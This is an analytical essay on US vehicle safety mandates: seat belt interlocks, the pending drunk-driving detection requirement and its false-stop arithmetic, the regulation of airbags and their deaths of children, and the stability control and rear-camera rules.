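Some opponents of the interlock accepted that government should stop drunk drivers, who kill other people, but argued that a driver without a belt endangers only himself. If they were right, the external-cost argument for mandates does not support the interlock.

One reply is that other people pay part of the cost of not wearing a seat belt. The Transportation Research Board cites an estimate that society would save $26 billion a year in medical care, lost productivity and other costs if everyone wore one. But much of that cost falls on the injured people and their families, and only the part that insurers, employers and taxpayers bear is external. A better reply, though it covers fewer cases, is that an unbelted passenger can injure others in the car by striking them in a crash.

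The other main reply is that most people who go without a belt haven't really decided to. In a survey that the Board cites, about a fifth of drivers wore belts only some or most of the time, and the reasons they gave were mostly short trips, hurry, discomfort or forgetting. Many said they would want to be wearing a belt in a crash. A device that prompts these drivers to buckle up helps them do what they already want to do, but a good reminder would be enough for that. The interlock is needed only for the roughly 4 percent who rarely or never wore a belt, and they have made a choice. They also have more crashes and traffic violations and drink more alcohol than other drivers, but making them wear belts does little to protect other people from their driving.

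Carmakers later showed that a reminder could increase seat belt use without preventing the car from being driven. Ford's BeltMinder chimes and flashes on and off for up to five minutes, and early research found that it raised belt use by 7 percent. Nearly two-thirds of the part-time belt users NHTSA interviewed called such reminders acceptable.

In 2012 Congress loosened the 1974 restrictions, allowing NHTSA to require longer reminders and to let carmakers use an interlock to meet certain standards. BMW asked for permission to do this in 2013, but NHTSA refused because it wanted more evidence that interlocks raise belt use. In January 2025 the agency published a rule requiring a longer warning for front seats and a new one for back seats.

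General Motors put a milder interlock in some 2015 fleet cars. The engine starts, but for 30 seconds the driver cannot shift into gear without buckling up. IIHS tested it on 32 Maryland drivers who had recently been ticketed for not wearing a belt. Half drove a car with an improved reminder for a week and then one with the interlock for a week, and their belt use rose from 85 to 89 percent of travel time. The others had the reminder for both weeks, and their belt use fell from 77 to 69 percent. The groups were very small and differed from the start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Six of the 16 interlock drivers got around the interlock by sitting on the belt, waiting out the 30 seconds or unbuckling during the trip.

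The Day also describes a second group, 16 drivers who said they always wore a belt. The interlock blocked all of them at first because they tried to shift into gear before buckling up. The Transportation Research Board had assumed that regular wearers would rarely or never notice such a device. About 80 percent of all participants still found the gearshift version acceptable, while only 32 percent favored one that blocked the ignition. IIHS estimated that gearshift interlocks would save at least 718 lives a year, about 7 percent of the 10,428 unbelted people who died in 2016.

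### The 2021 law on impaired driving

Drunk driving is a much stronger case for a device that stops a car from being driven. EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026) reports that NHTSA counted 11,904 deaths in crashes involving a drunk driver in 2024, about 30 percent of all road deaths. NHTSA's yearly breakdowns usually show that roughly 60 percent of those killed are the drunk drivers themselves. The rest, close to 5,000 people a year, are passengers, people in other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

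Congress acted in November 2021, in section 24220 of the *Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act*. It ordered a federal standard requiring "advanced drunk and impaired driving prevention technology" in new passenger vehicles. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, sets out the definition. The technology may work in either of two ways, or combine them:

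- It monitors how the driver performs, identifies whether the driver "may be impaired", and prevents or limits the car's operation if so.
- It detects whether the driver's blood alcohol concentration is at or above the legal limit of 0.08 grams per deciliter, and then prevents or limits the car's operation.

In both cases the system must be accurate and passive. NHTSA takes "passive" to mean that it works without any direct action by the people in the car. This rules out the kind of breathalyzer that many states require people with drunk-driving convictions to blow into before starting the engine.

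The phrase "may be impaired" does not mention alcohol, so it could also cover a driver who is tired, ill or on medication. "Limit" might mean a low top speed instead of an engine that won't start. Congress left the choice to NHTSA, so nobody can yet say exactly which freedom the mandate would remove.

The final rule was due by November 15, 2024. The law allows up to three more years if a standard could not meet the Safety Act's tests, and once a rule is issued, carmakers have two to three years to comply. In January 2024 the agency published an advance notice, a request for information that comes before a proposed rule, and received more than 18,000 comments. It missed the November deadline and reported its reasons to Congress in December. The law requires a report at least once a year, but the next one came 14 months later. In it, the agency said the findings had not changed materially and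 gave no date for a rule.

### Breath, touch and cameras

The most mature method measures alcohol in the breath. Since 2008 NHTSA and an industry group, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, have worked on a sensor to do this inside the car. Measuring the driver's ordinary breathing is difficult because cabin air dilutes it and passengers' breath mixes with it. Some states are testing cars with a version that is not passive, since the driver must direct a breath at the sensor.

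The same program is developing a touch sensor, which shines light into the skin and estimates alcohol from the light that comes back. The sensor could be built into the start button, so a driver would touch it without thinking about it. Like the breath sensor, it measures alcohol rather than how well someone drives, so it would treat an experienced drinker and an inexperienced one alike at the same alcohol concentration.

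Systems that use cameras and vehicle data track the driver's eyes and face, along with steering and lane position, to infer that something is wrong. Many cars already have cameras that look for drowsiness or inattention. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024) lists distinguishing between kinds of impairment among the unsolved problems. A camera also needs time to watch the driver, so the system may detect a problem only when the car is moving. NHTSA warns that a car that stops in its lane could be hit from behind or leave a drunk person stranded in an unfamiliar place.

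NHTSA's researchers reviewed 331 technologies and found no product on sale that could detect alcohol impairment while someone was driving. In 2024 the developers of a breath sensor expected it to be ready for licensing by the end of 2025 and to reach buyers 18 to 24 months later. In February 2026 NHTSA reported that the sensors were still not ready for cars sold to the public.

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the main campaign group behind the law, disputes this. Its chief government affairs officer, Stephanie Manning, told Carrier Management (2026) that it was "pushing back against this narrative that the technology doesn't exist". MADD also complains that progress has stalled because makers are waiting for a rule while regulators cite complexity. The second complaint is stronger. NHTSA itself says that no production car has the sensors, so it cannot study how conditions inside a vehicle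 affect them. The law also does not limit the agency to existing technology.

The Safety Act requires an objective test. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but it must validate the device before it can write the test. A bill in Congress would offer a $45 million prize for a working system, which might end the standstill without forcing anyone to buy an unproven system.

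### The arithmetic of false activation

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 622 million a day. Nearly all drivers are sober, so even a very low error rate would wrongly stop many of them. If every car had drunk-driving detection and it wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in 10,000, it would stop about 62,000 sober drivers a day, or 22.7 million a year.

The likelihood that a driver stopped by the device is drunk depends on how common drunk driving is. NHTSA cites an estimate by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, roughly one trip in 1,800. The last column below assumes that the device catches every episode.

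| Wrongful stops per sober trip | Sober drivers stopped per day | Per year | Share of stopped drivers who are sober |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 622,000 | 227 million | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 62,000 | 22.7 million | 15% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,200 | 2.3 million | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | 620 | 227,000 | 0.2% |

If a drunk-driving detector made one error in 1,000 trips, almost two out of three drivers it stopped would be sober. NHTSA uses this level of accuracy, 99.9 percent, as an example and says it knows of no technology claimed to come close to it. In its report, the agency warns of "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year at that level, counting both sober drivers stopped and drunk drivers missed. Applying the error rate to every trip gives 227 million errors a year, so the agency's range looks too low.

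The table's figures are based on errors being random, which they probably would not be. Most drivers have no alcohol in their bodies, and a breath or touch sensor should seldom mistake zero for 0.08. Its mistakes would mainly affect people who had drunk a little but were still under the limit. A camera system might make more mistakes with people who are tired or have an unusual face or way of moving. At an average rate of one error in 10,000 trips, someone who makes 1,000 trips a year would be wrongly stopped about once in ten years, but a few people could be wrongly stopped every week.

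A second test would help only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Two independent tests, each with an error rate of one in 10,000, would both fail once in 100 million trips. But if a passenger's breath or mouthwash caused a false reading the first time, it would probably cause another a minute later. Makers could also raise the threshold, but that would let more drunk drivers through.

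Suppose the device wrongly stopped drivers 22.7 million times a year but prevented half of the drunk-driving deaths recorded in 2024, about 5,950. At $14.2 million per death, the benefit would be about $85 billion a year, or $3,700 per wrongful stop. It would be about $1,500 per wrongful stop if we counted only the 40 percent of victims who were not the drunk driver. Most wrongful stops would cost far less than that, say a taxi fare or a missed hour of work. Some would be much worse, such as those that kept someone from reaching a hospital or escaping a fire or a violent partner. If one wrongful stop in about 3,800 led to a death, the device would cause as many deaths as it prevented.

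At one error in 1,000 trips, the benefit falls to $370 per wrongful stop, or $150 if only other people's lives count, and the case for the mandate becomes doubtful. This calculation omits injuries prevented, which would strengthen the case, and the price of the equipment, which would weaken it. On these assumptions, a device's error rate would need to be closer to one in 10,000 trips than to one in 1,000, and no known product achieves even one in 1,000.

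Supporters cite a higher estimate from IIHS, which calculates that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year when fully in use (MADD, 2026). That is 84 percent of drunk-driving deaths in 2024, so nearly every car on the road would need the device, and the device would have to catch nearly every drunk driver. The time needed to replace older cars would alone delay that result by decades.

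### The "kill switch" and the votes in Congress

The system in the car would decide whether the car can be driven. Opponents call the device a "kill switch", which suggests that an official could turn off a car remotely, but nothing in the statutory definition provides for that. Tennant (2026), writing in a conservative magazine, claims that the technology must be "open" and so would give outsiders access to the driver's data, but the definition doesn't require openness either. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejects the rumor that the devices will arrive next year.

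Supporters overstate their case too. MADD (2026) says the law affects only people who choose to drive while illegally drunk or high, but every buyer would pay for the device, it would check every driver on every trip, and its mistakes could affect sober drivers. MADD's *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that the law doesn't authorize anyone to collect, store, sell or share driver data, but the definition doesn't forbid it. NHTSA lists privacy and cybersecurity among the issues it must settle before it can propose a rule.

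The most serious objection came from Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, who asked how a driver could "appeal your roadside conviction" when a car shuts down. A refusal to start is not a conviction, but a sober driver stranded alone in a parking lot at midnight has no one to appeal to, while a driver wrongly suspected by police can ask for another test or go to court. Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* reports that Massie also appealed to a fundamental right to travel freely. That right has never included driving drunk, so this objection also depends on the device stopping sober drivers by mistake.

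Massie has twice tried to cut off money for the mandate. The House rejected the first attempt in November 2023 by 229 votes to 201, with 19 Republicans joining 210 Democrats against it, according to The Federalist (2023). The second failed 164 to 268 on January 22, 2026 (House Democratic Whip, *H.R. 7148*, 2026). In April, Representative Roy's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27* (2026) proposed repealing section 24220.

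Opponents did better in June, when the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for an amendment that would block implementation by denying money for writing the rule. The Secretary of Transportation would still have money to study the technology. One of the amendment's three sponsors, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, is a Democrat. Andy Harris, who chairs the House Freedom Caucus, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that Americans did not want "Big Brother riding shotgun". Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026) reports that the committee then approved the whole spending bill by 34 to 27.

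That bill has not become law. Congress instead passed a stopgap that continues funding at 2026 levels through December 11, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding*. The block will take effect only if a final spending law includes it. At the end of October 2026, NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026). The mandate therefore remains law, but it has not yet changed any cars.

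### Errors that the driver cannot correct

Drivers stopped by the 1974 interlock could leave within seconds by fastening a seat belt, even if groceries on the passenger seat had triggered it, but a sober driver stopped by an alcohol sensor has nothing to correct. Drunk driving harms other people far more than riding without a belt does, which justifies a harsher device, but an error would penalize a sober driver who caused none of that harm. An alcohol device should therefore have to be much more reliable than the interlock was.

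States can also use this kind of device more narrowly, by requiring breath interlocks for people with drunk-driving convictions. NHTSA considers them proven for this group, but MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) gives half the states failing grades for their interlock laws. The burden falls on people who have already endangered others, and no one else has to buy anything. But the 5.7 million attempts that MADD reports were prevented over twenty years average about 285,000 a year, compared with an estimated 127 million drunk trips a year. Stronger state laws could raise the number several times over and still miss most drunk drivers, including everyone the police have never caught.

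Safety ratings may lead carmakers to install such devices in some cars without a mandate. IIHS plans to count features that prevent impaired driving toward its top award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering adding them to its ratings. Parents of teenagers and companies with fleets might pay for such a car. Heavy drinkers, whose choice most affects other people, are the least likely to want one.

They would also have the strongest motive to disable a mandated device, as the owners of 1974 cars did, and federal law would not forbid them to do it themselves. An override button would let a sober driver use the car in an emergency, but a drunk driver could press it too. NHTSA could limit the number of overrides or have the car record each one, but the car would then keep the sort of data about its driver that both sides of the dispute say they do not want the government to see.

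## Airbags and the choice between a mandate and the market

The seat belt interlock was a stopgap until carmakers could install passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. One kind, the automatic belt, hangs from the door or runs on a motorized track and wraps around the driver when the door closes. The other, the airbag, inflates from the steering wheel or dashboard when a sensor detects the sudden deceleration of a crash.

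The government first proposed to require passive restraints in 1969, but almost thirty years passed before every new car had to have airbags. By then carmakers were putting them in nearly all cars anyway, and airbags had killed dozens of children.

### Delay and withdrawal

Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm*, counted about 60 official notices in which the government imposed, amended, withdrew and reimposed the passive-restraint rule. The 1972 version required passive restraints for everyone in the front seats of cars built after August 15, 1975. In 1974 the House passed a bill that would have banned both mandatory airbags and the interlock, according to Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974). The final law banned only the interlock, but it let Congress veto a passive-restraint rule.

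In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible. He still suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it, and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars to win people over. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and ordered passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984. NHTSA estimated that the restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

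The rule let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts, and NHTSA assumed that 60 percent of new cars would get airbags. But automatic belts were much cheaper. Arnould and Grabowski (1981), in *Auto Safety Regulation*, found very high benefits relative to costs for automatic belts and much more mixed results for airbags. By 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and owners could leave most of these belts unhooked.

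In 1981 NHTSA, by then under President Reagan, withdrew the rule. It had concluded that it could not count on belt use rising by even five percentage points, and it no longer thought the cost of about $1 billion reasonable. It also feared that a useless requirement would turn the public against safety equipment in general.

### What *State Farm* requires of an agency

Insurers led by State Farm sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not justified the withdrawal. All nine justices agreed that if people unhook automatic belts, that is a reason to stop accepting such belts but not an argument against airbags. NHTSA still considered airbags effective, yet its explanation never discussed requiring airbags alone.

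The decision tells an agency what it must do to withdraw a safety standard:

- It must pass the same test as when it issues one, which is that its action may not be "arbitrary and capricious". It has to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice.
- It must consider alternatives that the existing standard already allows, as this one allowed airbags. It does not have to consider every conceivable policy.
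- It must give its reasons at the time. Courts will not accept better ones that its lawyers think of later.
- It may withdraw a standard because the benefits are seriously uncertain, but it has to explain what the evidence shows and, as a rule, why it should not look for more evidence first.

The carmakers had argued that courts should treat a withdrawal like a decision never to regulate, which they review more leniently. The Court disagreed, because an agency that withdraws a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment. Buyers who want a requirement dropped therefore face a legal obstacle unrelated to the device's merits, because the agency must adequately explain its reversal. NHTSA could still have withdrawn the rule again with better reasons.

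The justices split five to four over the detachable belts. The majority thought that drivers' inertia would raise belt use, since an automatic belt keeps working until somebody unhooks it, while an ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip. Surveys had found more than twice the usual rate of belt use in cars with automatic belts, but those cars also had interlocks, and their owners had chosen the equipment. Justice Rehnquist, writing for the minority, thought NHTSA could reasonably doubt that the result would hold for people who hadn't chosen the belts.

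Rehnquist's doubt was reasonable in 1983, but later evidence favored the majority. When NHTSA observed drivers in 19 cities in 1987, 77 to 83 percent of those with non-motorized automatic belts were wearing them, compared with 42 percent of all drivers. In *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, Albaum (2005) adds that use of every type of automatic belt had declined by 1991.

### The 1984 compromise

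According to a Justice Department brief, Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued a rule in July 1984 that phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986. Under an escape clause that its critics called the "trapdoor", the government could drop the requirement if two-thirds of Americans lived in states with adequate seat belt laws by April 1989.

Carmakers now had a reason to want belt laws, so they set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby for them. Many insurers and safety groups wanted both belt laws and airbags, so they worked for laws that fell short of the federal criteria. The criteria included a fine of at least $25, but New Jersey capped its fine at $20. California's legislators wrote their law to lapse at once if the federal government counted it toward the two-thirds threshold.

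The country never reached the threshold, so every 1990 car needed passive restraints. The states also kept most of their belt laws, which left Americans with both of the restrictions Dole had offered as alternatives. This worked well for safety. In the 19 cities NHTSA surveyed, belt use among drivers rose from 14 percent in 1984 to 51 percent in 1991.

Carmakers could still meet the rule with automatic belts, and most did at first. The Transportation Research Board describes these belts as cumbersome and unreliable. Many covered only the shoulder, and a driver who forgot the separate lap belt could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. To encourage airbags, NHTSA agreed in 1987 to let cars with a driver airbag have just an ordinary belt for the passenger until September 1993. Ford had asked for this concession because it had not solved several problems with passenger airbags, including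 the danger to children sitting too close.

In December 1991 Congress ended carmakers' choice of equipment by requiring airbags on both sides of the front seat. All new cars had to have them by the 1998 model year, and all new light trucks, including vans, pickups and SUVs, by the 1999 model year.

### Did airbags need a mandate?

The first airbags sold poorly. General Motors sold barely 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976, though it made little effort to promote them. Ford offered a driver's airbag on two family sedans from the 1986 model year for about $815, by special order only, and had sold 1,453 such cars by May 1987. In a 1986 survey, a third of Americans said they would pay as much for airbags as for a car stereo with a cassette player, roughly what the government expected airbags to cost. Mercedes-Benz sold them easily to richer customers.

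Demand for airbags rose quickly once people heard about real crashes. In March 1990, two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Virginia. Both drivers walked away, and Chrysler used the story in its television advertising. That year, 27 percent of new cars had a driver's airbag. By 1994, 91 percent of car models had one, nearly always as standard equipment.

Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, judged the airbag market efficient. They found that buyers' willingness to pay for an airbag had risen as they heard about airbags from the media and friends, and that on average it had come to match the average cost of installing one. Carmakers were steadily adding airbags to the vehicles whose buyers would pay for them. In their 2026 paper, Maheshri and Winston conclude from these findings that the mandate was premature, and that Congress ignored the loss to people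 who valued an airbag at less than it added to the price of their car.

That loss can be large even when the average buyer breaks even. Suppose an airbag costs $400 and buyers' valuations are spread evenly between nothing and $800. If the airbag is optional, half of them buy it and gain $200 on average. A mandate makes the other half buy it too, and their average loss of $200 cancels the gain. External cost does not justify this mandate, because an airbag protects people inside the car. Insurers were also passing some of their savings on to buyers. State Farm, for instance, cut the relevant premium by 20 percent for a driver's airbag.

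Albaum replies that Mannering and Winston leave out how the market came to exist. In the early 1980s the companies that made airbags were close to giving up, and NHTSA kept them going with government contracts and persuasion. The 1984 rule then forced carmakers to install some kind of automatic protection. Albaum was an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbag requirements, and acknowledges that the book makes no claim to neutrality, but this part of the argument is persuasive. Under the rule, a carmaker that left out the airbag had to install an automatic belt, and Ford's motorized belts added $150 to the cost of a car. Buyers were also comparing airbags with automatic belts, so some of what they would pay for an airbag may have been the value of avoiding the belt.

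Evidence from Europe partly supports both the market and a mandate. European governments did not require airbags, yet the industry expected 40 to 50 percent of new European cars to have a driver's airbag by 1995. But Albaum says Europeans became interested only after hearing about American crashes, so the American rule may have created demand there too. Side airbags are better evidence for the market, since about a third of new American vehicles had them by the end of 2002 even though no rule required them.

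The dispute is easier to settle if one separates the 1984 rule from the 1991 law. The 1984 rule probably brought airbags to ordinary cars years earlier than buyers' demand alone would have done. The 1991 law seems to have added little for drivers of cars, and it didn't take much choice from them, because carmakers had already made airbags standard on all but a few new models. The law made the most difference on the passenger side of light trucks, where only 18 percent of new vehicles had an airbag in 1995, but passenger airbags were also the ones that were killing children.

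### How airbags killed children and small adults

The federal standard required an airbag to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. An unbelted man flies forward very fast, so the bag had to fill quickly and with great force. Anyone close to the bag when it inflated took that force on the head, neck or chest. This could happen to babies in rear-facing seats, whose heads are near the dashboard, to unbelted children, who slide forward when the driver brakes before a crash, and to short drivers, who sit close to the steering wheel. Most of the deaths caused by airbags happened in low-speed crashes, which the victims would probably have survived without an airbag.

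Albaum gives NHTSA's count of people killed by airbags up to June 1, 1998:

| | Killed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40 | 30 were women, 12 of them 5 feet 2 inches or shorter; 22 drivers were apparently unbelted |
| Infants | 13 | 10 were in rear-facing seats and 2 on an adult's lap |
| Older children | 48 | 40 were apparently unrestrained |
| Adult passengers | 4 | |
| Total | 105 | |

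Airbags saved far more people than they killed. *Sudden Impact* (Lomasky, 1997), a critique of the mandate, puts the ratio at about two dozen to one. But that figure combines driver and passenger airbags, which had very different records. According to NHTSA, airbags had saved 1,828 people by March 1997, of whom only 189, or about 10 percent, were passengers. Yet passengers made up 62 percent of the deaths in the table.

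In 1996 NHTSA estimated that passenger airbags reduced deaths in frontal crashes by about 18 percent among people aged 13 and over, but raised the risk of death for children under 13 by 13.5 percent. It left the figure for children out of its press release. IIHS estimated the increase at 33 percent for children under 10.

Suppose that without airbags 1,000 front-seat passengers would die in frontal crashes, 100 of them under 13. By NHTSA's estimates, airbags would save 162 of the older passengers but kill 13 or 14 more children. Total deaths would fall by about 15 percent, so the requirement would easily pass a cost-benefit test even though it would make children less safe.

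Lomasky objects that the government was knowingly making one identifiable group safer at the expense of another, since the victims of airbags were mostly young, old, frail or short. Donald Huelke, a researcher at the University of Michigan, had defended airbags by comparing them to the polio vaccine, which gives a few people polio. The comparison fails for people who can tell beforehand that they are in the endangered group. Parents normally expect a vaccine to benefit their child, but they could expect only harm from an airbag in front of a baby in a rear-facing seat.

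The unbelted crash test makes the objection stronger. Airbags needed so much force because the standard required them to protect adults who refused to wear a belt, and small people who did buckle up bore some of the resulting risk. But most people could easily avoid the danger by putting children in the back seat, wearing a belt and sitting at least ten inches from the steering wheel. IIHS found that nearly all women under 5 feet 2 inches could sit that far back once someone showed them how.

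People could take these precautions only if they knew about the danger, and both the government and the market did a poor job of informing them. In 1992 the carmakers' association asked NHTSA to require a label saying that airbags could seriously injure or kill someone close to the steering wheel. IIHS opposed the label, arguing in part that nobody had shown a need for it. As late as 1997, a Harvard survey found that 59 percent of Americans believed airbags saved more children than they killed, when the opposite was true. The demand that Mannering and Winston measured had grown out of stories about survivors. Families with small children who were willing to pay a lot for a passenger airbag were probably making a mistake.

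### Switches, weaker airbags and a new standard

Federal law prohibited garages from disconnecting an airbag, even for an owner with good reason to fear it. In January 1997 NHTSA proposed to let garages disconnect airbags for any owner who asked and signed a consent form. Most members of the public who wrote in supported the proposal. Carmakers and major insurers opposed disconnection on demand because they expected people to give up protection they needed.

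The final rule, in November 1997, allowed an on-off switch instead, and only with NHTSA's approval. Owners had to state that they, or someone who used their vehicle, belonged to one of four groups:

- infants in rear-facing seats who could not ride in the back
- children aged 1 to 12 who could not ride in the back
- people with certain medical conditions
- drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the steering wheel

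By October 1999 NHTSA had approved 57,183 requests for airbag switches, but it knew of only 11,195 that had been installed. The other owners may still have wanted one, because many garages refused the work for fear of lawsuits. In July 1998 NHTSA could list only one willing business in Alabama. Still, few owners had asked for a switch, given that some 75 million vehicles had airbags by then.

The Mercatus Center (1998), a research center at George Mason University, argued for giving consumers information and leaving control of the switch to them rather than imposing another mandate. This would have met Lomasky's objection, since each person at risk could have opted out. But the buyer is not always the person in the seat, and a parent may forget to turn the airbag off for a child or back on for the next adult.

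Changing the airbags themselves did more good. In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers make them less powerful, by an expected 20 to 35 percent. The agency thought this might lead to more deaths among unbelted adults than it prevented among children, but it went ahead. Ricardo Martinez, who ran NHTSA at the time, later said that "we were willing to lose the lives of young adults to save children."

In 1999 NHTSA reported that the weaker airbags injured fewer people and that, despite earlier fears, overall death rates had not changed significantly. Much of the force that killed children had apparently not been needed to protect adults, so the original standard had put children at risk without much benefit to adults. Deaths caused by airbags fell from 53 in 1997 to 18 in 2000 and 6 in 2002, partly because parents moved children to the back seat.

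Congress ordered a better standard in 1998, and NHTSA issued it in May 2000. Carmakers now had to test with dummies representing a small woman and children aged one, three and six, as well as an average man. For the child dummies, a car could pass either by keeping the airbag from inflating or by inflating it gently enough to do little harm. NHTSA also cut the top speed of the unbelted barrier test from 30 to 25 mph, because a crash at 30 involves 44 percent more energy than one at 25 and would have required a more forceful airbag. The new requirements first applied to cars in the 2004 model year, after most of the fall in deaths had happened.

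Airbags were less effective than their early supporters hoped. In 1984 NHTSA expected an airbag alone to cut front-seat deaths by 20 to 40 percent. Its 2001 estimate for drivers was 14 percent, or 51 percent for an airbag and a belt together. If a belt alone prevents 45 percent of deaths, the airbag reduces a belted driver's remaining risk by about 11 percent. These estimates don't account for changes in how people drive. Winston and colleagues found no significant effect of airbags on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers with airbags drove faster. By January 2004 NHTSA credited airbags with saving almost 14,000 people, little more than it had once expected passive restraints to save every year. The total was low partly because most cars on the road had no airbags for much of that time, and partly because wider use of seat belts left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

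## Electronic stability control and rear cameras: two mandates with different costs per life saved

After mandating airbags, which protect people during a crash, the federal government required two features that help drivers avoid crashes, electronic stability control (ESC) in 2007 and rear cameras in 2014. When NHTSA issued each rule, it expected carmakers to put the equipment in more than 70 percent of new vehicles even without a mandate. By the agency's own figures, the benefits of the ESC rule far exceeded its cost, while the camera rule cost more than its measured benefits.

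### How stability control works

A car goes out of control when it no longer turns at the rate the driver is steering. If the driver takes a curve too fast, the rear tires may slide outward and the car may spin, or the front tires may slide and the car may run wide. A skilled driver can sometimes stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but few ordinary drivers would manage this in a panic.

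NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) explains how ESC detects a skid. Sensors measure the steering angle, the speed, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating left or right. A computer uses the first three to work out the driver's intended path and the yaw rate that fits it. When a car follows a steady circle, the correct yaw rate is the sideways acceleration divided by the speed. At 50 mph and a sideways acceleration of 0.4 g, the car should rotate by about 10 degrees a second. If the yaw sensor reads 15 degrees a second, the rear is sliding out.

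The computer then brakes a single wheel. In a left-hand curve, braking the right front wheel pulls the nose back to the right and stops a spin. If the car is running wide, braking the left rear wheel pulls it further into the curve. The system also cuts engine power and often acts before the driver notices anything wrong. It cannot create grip, so a car going much too fast will still leave the road, and it does not help a driver who has fallen asleep.

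A few members of the public objected that ESC would take control away from the driver. The objection is weak, because the system turns the car in the direction the driver is steering. NHTSA also let carmakers provide an off switch, which drivers can use to free a car stuck in sand, for example, or to drive on a racetrack. With few exceptions, ESC must turn back on when the car is next started.

The standard includes a test in which a machine steers a car through a swerve as it coasts at 50 mph. One second after the steering wheel returns to straight ahead, the car's yaw rate must have dropped to 35 percent of its peak or less. NHTSA had no practical test of how well ESC corrects a car that runs wide in a turn, so it also required certain equipment, such as the ability to brake each of the four wheels separately. The agency said that existing ESC systems already had this equipment, though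 prescribing parts can discourage new designs.

### Why buyers undervalued it

Carmakers put ESC in 10 percent of vehicles for the 2003 model year and 29 percent for 2006. NHTSA's estimates imply that many more buyers should have wanted it. The agency expected ESC to save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it, or one life for every 1,800 to 3,200 vehicles sold. NHTSA then valued preventing a death at $3.75 million, which made ESC worth roughly $1,200 to $2,100 per vehicle, before discounting and without counting injuries. The whole system cost $479, including $368 for antilock brakes, which most vehicles were getting anyway.

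NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) gives as a possible reason that some of the benefit goes to other people, such as those in other cars or in the traffic jam behind a crash. This cannot explain much, because most of the people ESC saves are in the car that has it. Single-vehicle crashes accounted for all the deaths that the rule would prevent in the agency's low estimate and 83 percent of them in its high estimate.

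Poor information seems a more likely explanation. The American crash studies that NHTSA cited went back only to 2004. Carmakers sold similar systems under different names, including StabiliTrak, Vehicle Stability Control and Electronic Stability Program. Buyers would not notice ESC on an ordinary test drive, and drivers who think they would never lose control see little reason to pay for it. But the share of new vehicles with ESC almost tripled in three years, so buyers and carmakers may already have been correcting the mistake.

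### What the stability control rule cost and saved

NHTSA had first tried to reduce rollovers by informing buyers. In 2001 it added rollover resistance to its safety ratings, and carmakers responded by making many SUVs wider, but buyers still wanted tall vehicles, which limited the gain. In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a rule to reduce rollovers and gave it until April 2009. NHTSA finished the rule two years early, requiring ESC on nearly every new light vehicle from September 2011.

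By the summer of 2006, carmakers planned to put ESC in 71 percent of vehicles for the 2011 model year. NHTSA therefore counted only the benefits of adding ESC to the remaining 29 percent, which it expected to save 1,547 to 2,534 lives and prevent about 47,000 to 66,000 injuries a year. The cost averaged $58 across all new vehicles, or $985 million a year. The average was low because most vehicles needed no added equipment and many others already had antilock brakes, so adding ESC to them cost only $111 each.

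Later evaluations found that ESC worked well, though probably less well than NHTSA had forecast. The agency had expected ESC to prevent 71 percent of car rollovers and 84 percent of SUV rollovers in single-vehicle crashes. Its 2011 evaluation found that ESC reduced fatal crashes that began with a rollover by 56 percent in cars and 74 percent in light trucks and vans. The two sets of figures cover slightly different outcomes, so they can't be compared exactly.

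NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011-2015* estimates that ESC saved 1,949 lives in 2015, up from 896 in 2011, and more than 7,000 over the five years. Roughly half the vehicles on the road had ESC by 2015, judging from registration data in NHTSA (2017). Doubling the 2015 figure gives about 3,900 lives a year for a fully equipped fleet, well below the original forecast's low end of 5,300. Even 3,900 may be too high, since the vehicles with ESC were newer and people drive newer vehicles more.

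The shortfall hardly weakens the case for the rule. If the mandate accounts for 29 percent of those 3,900 lives saved, that is about 1,130 people a year at a cost of roughly $870,000 each, not counting any injuries it prevents.

### The rear-camera law and its delays

In 2002 a father on Long Island backed his SUV into the driveway and killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, although he had checked his mirrors and looked over his shoulder. *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis* (Sunstein, 2019) describes the death and the regulation that followed. Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, had a part in the regulation as head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012.

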